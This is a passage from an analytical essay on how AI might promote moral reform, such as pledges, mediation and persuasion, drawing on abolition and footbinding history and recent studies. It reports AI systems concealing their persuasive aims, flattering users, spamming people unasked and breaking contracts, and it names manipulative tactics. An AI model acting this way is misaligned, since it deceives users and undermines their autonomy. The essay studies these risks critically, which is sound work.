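Changing opinions would have done little for the Chinese parents who already thought footbinding useless. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did. In two experiments, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI model about a real petition or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. They could then sign the petition with their own name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

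In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could combine all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. An AI might therefore do more by helping people act on what they believe than by changing the minds of people who disagree.

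Some of the other strategies are less innocent than giving facts. One was to lead people through a series of growing commitments, another to have them imagine how much they would regret doing nothing, and a third to tell them they were the kind of person who acts on their values. An AI that only informed people about the issue would keep about two-thirds of the best strategy's effect, which is a strong reason not to use the others.

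Hackenburg and colleagues found fairly consistent results across the eight petitions in their first experiment, including one to end the suffering of mother pigs and another asking the government to let asylum seekers work. So an AI can apparently win some support for those who have little or no voice in politics, including animals that can't correct what it says on their behalf. The models argued for these groups rather than speaking as members of them. Canvassers have had lasting success by relaying the experiences of people in an excluded group, and an AI could relay real testimony in the same way. It would have a much weaker case for inventing an asylum seeker's story, since readers valued Equiano's book partly because he had been a slave.

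The last of the 2026 experiments against human experts found a similar result for donations. The AI competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence, compared with an unrelated conversation. When participants received another £1 four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

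A signature and a few pence are small sacrifices, and all the participants had volunteered for paid surveys. The experiments show that AI, like Britain's abolitionists, can get people with little at stake to sign a petition, but not that it could persuade people with as much to lose as a plantation owner.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Unlike manipulation, persuasion gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves. Measuring only how far opinions moved can't distinguish the two. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, studied why people follow an AI's moral advice. They gave people everyday dilemmas between helping themselves and helping others, along with a recommendation. The advice was equally persuasive whether it was attributed to an AI or a human philosopher, and whether or not the AI had given sensible advice earlier.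 Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

People apparently accept advice that seems good enough, without weighing the reasons for it. An AI could therefore give honest, excellent reasons and still persuade people mainly because they trust it. It would not have manipulated them, but they would have learned little that could help them judge the next case. Anderson judges a moral change by whether people reached it through learning, and by that standard a change produced this way would be poor evidence of moral progress.

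Selective use of true facts is harder to classify. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to cook for dinner, and it mentions five true facts about how farms treat pigs but leaves out that some farms treat them much better. The user can weigh each fact mentioned, but the chatbot has largely determined the outcome by choosing which ones to include. Abolitionists also selected their evidence, but readers knew that the diagram of the *Brookes* came from campaigners, while someone asking for a recipe has no reason to expect campaigning. A useful test is whether the user would still be persuaded after hearing what the chatbot left out.

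Making many claims quickly can have much the same effect even if each one is true, because nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a conversation partner's claims that were false and people's sense that the partner had made things up.

Hiding the aim is a clearer case. The chatbot in Hong Kong had instructions to act as a neutral coach while it pushed people's ratings up or down, and the models in the petition experiments had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone. In both cases listeners didn't know that the system was trying to persuade them, which most people would want to know before deciding how far to trust what it said. The researchers told the petition participants afterward, but a system acting on its own might never tell people.

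An AI might lose little persuasiveness by being open about its aim. The 2026 comparison with human experts cites research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Teng and colleagues cite another study, in which a biased writing assistant changed people's views even after a warning about the bias. A system with good arguments therefore has little excuse for hiding its purpose. But the same findings suggest that disclosure doesn't protect people very well, so an AI that announces its aim could still be manipulating them.

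The number of listeners also matters. Teng and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 900 million. Benezet's opponents could answer him with pamphlets of their own, and readers saw both. If one AI system gives the same argument to hundreds of millions of people in private, nobody else may be present to object, and any mistake reaches all of them. Even if each conversation were fair, the system would still have more influence over a society's morals than any one person should.

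Agreement would also become weaker evidence. Huemer's case for moral progress depends on people reaching similar conclusions independently, and people who all consulted the same AI would not have reached theirs independently. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* that the AI models researchers use to describe a culture are now also part of it and change it. An AI that checked its moral views against public opinion might therefore be partly measuring its own influence.

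### What developers allow

The companies that build these systems have rules about influencing users. In 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, barred them from ever steering users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Steering included psychological manipulation, selective emphasis, and leaving out relevant facts. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency.

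Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models forbids them to influence people with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. It warns that copies of one model make the same mistakes in many conversations at once.

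These rules would forbid what the Hong Kong chatbot did. They would also forbid the selective answer about pigs, at least if the model left out the better farms to change what the user ate. But they bind only the companies that adopt them. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o. A campaigner with modest resources and no such rules could do the same.

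The rules also depend on which moral questions people already regard as settled. The 2025 Model Spec told models to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong, but to present several perspectives on contested questions. A chatbot following the same rules in Britain in 1770 would probably have treated slavery as contested if asked about it, and given the planters' case alongside Benezet's. Benezet's argument would still have been new to many Britons.

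Anthropic's constitution leaves somewhat more room for a model to disagree with the moral views of its time. It says that Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues by default, but it also expresses the hope that if Claude comes to see further than people do, it will use legitimate dialogue and argument to help them see further too. Doing both can be hard, as with factory farming. If a user asks whether eating pork is wrong, Claude can give the strongest arguments on each side and perhaps say which it finds more convincing. But most people who buy pork never ask, and raising the subject with a user who only wants a recipe for pork chops would be close to campaigning.

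## Pledges, status, movements and law: what an AI could do without force

A chatbot can convince a parent that a custom is wrong, but the parent still lives among neighbors who follow it. Many Chinese families who thought footbinding was useless kept doing it because they couldn't count on anyone else to stop. An AI system that talked with every family in a district could tell them how many others were ready to stop, without having to change anyone's moral views.

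### Pledges that wait for enough people

A conditional pledge binds nobody until enough people have signed it. American parents already use one to delay giving their children smartphones. Parents who sign the Wait Until 8th pledge promise to wait until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14, if at least ten families from the same grade and school do the same. The signers stay anonymous until the tenth family joins. Wait Until 8th had counted more than 130,000 pledges by October 2025. In Fairplay's *Why I Pledged Wait Until 8th*, the parent of an eight-year-old girl says parents often give in because they fear isolating their children. With the threshold, they don't have to worry about being the only family to sign.

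The organizers chose a threshold of ten, which may not suit every school. An AI could ask each family privately how large the group would have to be for them to join. Suppose a grade has 60 families. Six would join a group of ten, nine more would join only a group of 15, and another 15 would join only a group of 30. The remaining 30 don't want to join at all. A pledge with a threshold of ten would fail with six signatures. But 30 families would accept a group of 30, so the AI could propose a pledge of that size. Half the grade would then change on the same day without anyone changing their mind about phones.

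The best threshold also depends on whether people will keep their word. In the footbinding example, members could still gain by breaking the pledge until membership passed the tipping point of 37.5 percent of families. In a marriage market of 1,000 families, a pledge that takes effect at the critical mass of 300 signatures therefore relies on members' honor. If it takes effect at 376, each member does better by keeping its promise, and the other families have a reason to join. But the extra 76 signatures might take years to collect, or never come.

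At the Somali village meetings, everyone could see how few people had stepped into the circle. Anonymity helps with this problem because a pledge that never takes effect exposes nobody. But if an AI publishes private opinion only when the news is encouraging, people will learn to treat its silence as bad news. It would do better either to promise beforehand to publish the result whatever it is, or not to ask. Keeping a list of signers is also dangerous. In Kenya around 1930, when cutting had become a sign of loyalty to the Kikuyu, a list of families who privately opposed it could have done them great harm.

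People might also let AI agents make such promises for them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents could use assurance contracts, in which each party commits only if enough others do, as on the funding site Kickstarter. But *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that current agents broke contracts when it was convenient, and concluded that they would need outside incentives to comply, so for now an AI is better suited to recording such promises than to making them.

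A reliable way to make promises can also serve bad causes. Neighbors who use it to give up a custom together could also use it to boycott one family until it leaves town. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems that can make credible commitments could make extortion easier.

### Finding terms that people accept

Families who want to give up cutting may still disagree about what to promise. Some might insist on keeping the feast, while others want a new ceremony. AI mediators could help them agree on the wording.

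*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known AI mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system drafts many possible group statements and predicts how each member would rank them. It treats the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticize this statement, and the system revises it by the same method.

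The original experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements. Groups also ended up less divided, so the process changed some opinions as well as summarizing them. However, the groups had at most five members, who never spoke to one another and had no stake in the outcome. Tessler and colleagues also point out that people could misstate their opinions to sway the result in their favor.

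Tessler and colleagues suggest reaching a town of 1,000 by dividing it into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then repeating the process among the groups. That still takes a lot of people's time, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. But changing a social norm may require people to take part themselves. A family gives up a custom when it expects its neighbors to do the same, and an agreement between their AI representatives may do little to create that expectation.

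Mediators can also calm a quarrel. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller arguing with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an untrained human mediator or none. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. It may also have helped the two sides find better deals when their priorities differed, but that result was only marginally significant. A refund is easy to trade for a deleted review, but there is less to trade in a dispute with parents who think an uncut girl is unclean.

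### Whose respect counts

On Christmas Day 2025, the programmer Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, received an email from an AI agent thanking him for his life's work. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his response, in which he cursed the senders and said he couldn't remember being so angry. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project that gives AI systems open-ended goals and lets the public watch. That day's goal was to perform random acts of kindness. According to AI Village's own account, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers. After complaints, they began designing ways to ask for consent first.

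Another recipient, Rich Hickey, complained in *Thanks AI!* that the message expressed "an emotion unfelt." If people don't believe an AI can admire them, they are unlikely to be ashamed when it condemns them. But a few angry programmers are not a representative sample. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed how 1,500 people in 75 countries said an AI should behave, and found that some wanted it to be human-like while others rejected this. An AI's disapproval might therefore matter to some people and not at all to others.

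People's stated preferences about AI don't always match how they respond to it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked people with a personal problem what kind of support mattered to them. Participants valued esteem from someone close 0.64 standard deviations more than esteem from an AI. Yet people who discussed their problem with a flattering chatbot rated the esteem it gave them 0.73 standard deviations higher than people who talked with a neutral one did. When another group tried flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 percent chose to continue with the flattering one.

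An AI's approval can make people treat one another worse, the opposite of what a reformer wants. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments about personal conflicts. People who received flattering responses were 28 percent less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 10 percent less willing in the other. So an AI's approval can help people excuse themselves, but its disapproval may have much less effect, because a user who dislikes being criticized can switch to a chatbot that flatters.

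Shaming by outsiders has had mixed results. Foreign ridicule of footbinding probably influenced Chinese officials who wanted foreigners' respect, and Chinese reformers adopted the argument. In Kenya, the missions' condemnation of female genital cutting helped turn it into a symbol of resistance. An AI from an American company would have no schools to offer, as the missions did, and it would look a lot like them if it called a Kenyan custom shameful.

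An AI might still enter an honor world over time. Leibo and colleagues argue that an individual's standing depends on the community's recognition. They imagine an AI that has looked after a small community's history and language, tutored its children and advised its leaders for generations. People might come to regard it as an elder, and an elder can say that a custom disgraces the family. But the company that maintained the software could then change the elder's views with an update.

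For now, an AI could do more by reporting the opinions of people whose respect already counts. A young officer in 1840 might have refused a challenge if he had known how many senior officers would think no less of him. The same method could become oppressive if an AI kept a permanent record of who had behaved honorably, because someone like Captain Robertson could no longer hope that another regiment hadn't heard about his quarrel.

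### Working for a movement

AI can now do much of the kind of work Thomas Clarkson did for the British campaign. He collected evidence, wrote to sympathizers in distant towns and helped them form committees. An AI could also translate the testimony of people who had suffered under a practice and answer questions about it at any hour. The petition experiments showed that AI can get people to sign a petition they already agree with.

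But signatures carry less weight when they are easy to collect. The petitions of 1792 were impressive partly because they took so much work to organize, and a legislator who knows that an AI can gather 400,000 names in a week has reason to ignore them. The sugar boycott was harder to dismiss because people had to give something up. An AI can't do that itself, so it would be more useful helping people organize a boycott than sending out more petitions. It must also never pose as a crowd. With enough false accounts, it could play the part of the confederates in Centola's naming game and convince people that a view has supporters who don't exist.

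An AI organizer also isn't one of the people the practice wrongs, which matters most when deciding what to demand. An AI that tested slogans on the British public in 1787 would probably have found Ottobah Cugoano's demand to end slavery itself unpopular and advised the committee to drop it. One safeguard is to let the people affected decide the demands and have the AI only pursue them. Factory-farmed animals can't give an AI instructions, so a campaign for them would depend more on the judgment of the AI or of human allies.

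### Advice to lawmakers

Laws can change more quickly and deliberately than unwritten norms, as Leibo and colleagues note, and a change in the law sometimes changes the norms too. They cite research showing that this happened with social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic. An AI could help a legislature by estimating how many people have already given up a practice, so that a ban doesn't come too early. It could also warn that a sudden, strict law might leave nobody willing to report offenders.

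Whether such advice is consistent with renouncing force depends partly on what the law does. Repealing a law against same-sex relationships removes a use of force. When the British government refused to pay the widow of an officer killed in a duel, it put pressure on officers without threatening anyone with prison. Imprisoning parents who subject a daughter to genital cutting is force, and an adviser who designed the penalty would share responsibility for it even if only the police physically enforced it.

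An AI that refused to help with any law backed by punishment would have had to refuse to help draft the 1833 act that freed Britain's slaves. A narrower rule seems more sensible, under which the AI gives lawmakers evidence when they ask for it, including evidence against the ban they want, and leaves the decision to institutions that voters can remove. This works only if lawmakers can check the advice. If they approve whatever the AI recommends, it is in effect deciding where the state uses force.

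### Making the alternative cheaper

Taiwan's sugar growers hired women who could walk well, and they didn't have to believe footbinding was wrong to do so. An AI could look for other changes that don't depend on moral persuasion, such as a meat substitute that costs less than pork. This would reach shoppers who never talk to an AI about the treatment of pigs, and they would still be free to buy pork.

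Easy alternatives don't always replace the original practice. Duelists made their custom much safer in the eighteenth century, which may have helped it last, and Somali families seem to have settled on a milder form of cutting instead of stopping. Some practices also remain profitable however good the alternative is, as slavery did.

People who switch because of the price also may not have learned anything, so they might return to pork if it became cheap again. A new product can ruin farmers and slaughterhouse workers who had no say in its design. An AI could reduce that harm by helping them find other work, which might also give many of them less reason to defend the old practice.

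### When the well-behaved lose out

AI systems could also support better behavior by refusing to take part in worse behavior. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, use game theory to show how such refusals might defeat their own purpose. They imagine a future in which people deal with one another through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unrestricted one, which can also cheat, and can see which kind the other has chosen.

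In their numerical example, two strangers meet once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people care only about these payoffs. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 in satisfaction when both sides cooperate, which makes mutual cooperation worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they could get by cheating.

Nobody can see what type the other person is, so a conditional cooperator cooperates only if the chance that the other person will cooperate is at least one half. If fewer than half of the population are conditional cooperators, everybody cheats and gets a payoff of 1, including people who would have preferred to cooperate.

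Moral AI solves this problem at first. When one conditional cooperator adopts it, others can see that cooperating is safe. The first adopter gains 5 when meeting another conditional cooperator, by getting 6 from mutual cooperation instead of 1, and loses 1 when meeting a selfish person. If *x* is the share of conditional cooperators, adoption is worthwhile when 5*x* > 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above one-sixth.

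Suppose that *x* is 40 percent. By Ao and Wu's formula, 70 percent of the conditional cooperators then adopt moral AI. The rest keep an unrestricted AI, cooperate with the adopters and protect themselves against everyone else. Leaving out the extra satisfaction, the average payoffs are as follows:

| Person | Without moral AI | With moral AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator who adopts it | – | 1.20 |
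| Conditional cooperator who doesn't | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 1.00 | 2.12 |

Everyone is better off than before, but selfish people gain most because they can cheat the adopters. Ao and Wu assume that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls from 40 percent toward one-sixth, and the use of moral AI falls to zero. In the end everybody cheats again, as they did before moral AI existed, but fewer of them would have liked to cooperate. Without moral AI, the two types would have earned the same, and the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent.

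This process would slow if the AI's restriction were harder to see. If people could recognize a moral AI only 80 percent of the time, adoption would end when conditional cooperators were still about 21 percent of the population. But if the restriction had a small flaw that left the user free to cheat 5 percent of the time, the AI would remain attractive for longer, and their share would fall to about 16 percent.

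Ao and Wu then let people refuse to deal with anyone whose AI they don't trust. In one stable outcome, everybody adopts moral AI and turns away anyone who hasn't. Even selfish people adopt it, because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types then earn 3, and the erosion stops. But refusal doesn't guarantee this, because in other stable outcomes selfish people still earn more than moral people.

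The societies against footbinding had a similar protection, since members' sons would refuse brides with bound feet, and Quakers expelled slaveholders. An AI that encourages good conduct should therefore avoid asking people to give up an advantage alone. Ao and Wu cite earlier work on programs that can inspect one another and use what they find to cooperate. Such programs would also protect their users from cheats.

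The model is not a forecast. Real people meet again, remember who cheated and talk about it, which makes cheating less profitable. Ao and Wu also don't say how quickly preferences would change. If the change takes several generations, a reform that needs twenty years could be over long before the erosion mattered.

### Social pressure can coerce too

Refusing to deal with people is a form of ostracism. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill warned that society can be more oppressive than the law, because social pressure reaches further into daily life and is harder to escape. Captain Robertson's regiment despised him even though the court took his side. If an AI coordinated disapproval across a whole country, someone like him might have no place there to escape it.

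But Mill's argument doesn't protect every custom. He mainly objected to pressure on conduct that concerns only the person doing it, and he thought public opinion could fairly punish people who harmed others in ways the law didn't cover. Parents can't easily appeal to Mill to defend footbinding, because it harms a child who can't refuse, though two gentlemen who both want to duel have a better case.

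He also thought people were free to avoid someone's company as long as they didn't make a show of it. A similar limit would suit an AI. It could help parents find marriage partners for their children among families that have given up cutting, but it shouldn't publish the names of families that haven't. This limit is hard to keep, because a boycott can ruin a family even if nobody announces it. So an AI that renounces force still has a duty to limit the pressure it organizes, and to make sure that people who resist can still earn a living and find friends.

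### Agreement without a fight

Anderson argues that people discover moral mistakes when those who suffer from a rule challenge it and disrupt its operation. An AI skilled at producing agreement could end the dispute before anyone had learned from it. Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine overvalues agreement and leaves people to write and rate opinions in private, with no chance to argue with one another. The machine's designers also removed questions likely to provoke extreme views. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe also worries about the kind of agreement such a machine produces and its effect on people's autonomy.

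The Commons debate of 1792 on the slave trade shows the danger of using AI to find a compromise. An AI mediator looking for a statement that both abolitionists and the planters' allies could accept would probably have proposed ending the trade gradually. The House chose that compromise, and the trade continued for fifteen years. The Africans on the ships had no part in the debate, so even a perfectly fair summary of the members' opinions would have left out their views.

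Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. A mediator can state what a group still disagrees about, and its designers can give minority opinions extra weight. In the original experiments, the system gave those opinions more than proportional weight after people had submitted criticisms. But people learned things from a slave's escape that they could not have learned from any written opinion. An AI mediator should leave room for strikes and boycotts, and shouldn't treat a town's quiet as proof that nobody there has a complaint.

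Legitimate moral change is also hard to tell from successful manipulation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI systems that represent people's values only as preference rankings. Such a system would register the rejection of slavery as one more change in taste, with nothing to mark it as progress. Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent people's reasons too, so that they can distinguish a change people would endorse on reflection from one that outside pressure produced.

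Endorsement afterward isn't enough, because a person whose values an AI has changed will judge the result by the new values and may approve of it for that reason alone. A stricter test would be whether people accept the method beforehand, given a full description of what the AI intends to do. Parents who sign a conditional pledge have clearly accepted the method, but people who receive slightly altered news every day for ten years have not, even if they end up kinder.

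### Mistakes, and the cost of waiting

American temperance reformers used pledges, sincere arguments and a strong organization to promote a moral view that most Americans later rejected. An AI in 1830 might well have helped them, because it could not have relied on its own confidence to tell a cause like temperance from one like abolition. An AI should therefore prefer steps that people can undo. Parents who regret pledging not to give their children smartphones can still buy them. A trial in a few villages, with results everyone can see, also does less damage if the advice is wrong than giving the same advice to a whole country at once.

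Staying out of moral questions has risks of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model personal assistants that learn a user's values and reflect them back. Because an assistant learns from the user's past, it pulls the user toward older views. If the values that suit society drift at a steady speed *v*, the user lags behind them by

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*) × *v*,

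where *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how quickly the user learns from experience. With their standard values of 0.1 for *λ* and 0.05 for *w*, the lag is 20*v* when the assistant has no influence. It doubles to 40*v* when *α* is 0.1 and reaches 100*v* when *α* is 0.4.

An assistant that is designed only to please its users could thus slow a moral revolution without ever giving an opinion. But the model assumes that social change should be followed, and a society can also drift toward cruelty, in which case the delay would do some good. A system that learns quickly about its users and shows them opposing views would at least not hold them to what they thought years ago.

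All this caution prolongs the suffering of people subjected to a practice. Forty-six years passed between the founding of the society against the slave trade in 1787 and the act that ended slavery in Britain's colonies. Anyone who could have freed the slaves at the start of that period by a bloodless threat would have needed a very good reason not to make it. The usual argument for patience is that force tends to backfire, as it did in Meru and with China's early edicts against footbinding. That argument doesn't hold for slavery, which the revolution in Haiti and the law in Britain's colonies both ended faster than persuasion was ending it.

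A better defense is that people can't yet check a powerful AI's moral judgment well enough to let it compel them. An AI that used force whenever it was certain would be most dangerous when it was certain and wrong. This is a reason for the AI not to use force itself, but it doesn't require the AI to oppose everyone else's use of force. The AI could refuse to help owners recapture people who had escaped and could tell Parliament exactly what happened on the estates.

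Even so, an AI under this rule would sometimes have to abandon people with a just cause. It could have helped Samuel Sharpe's followers spread their strike in Jamaica, but it would have had to stop helping those who began burning the estates.
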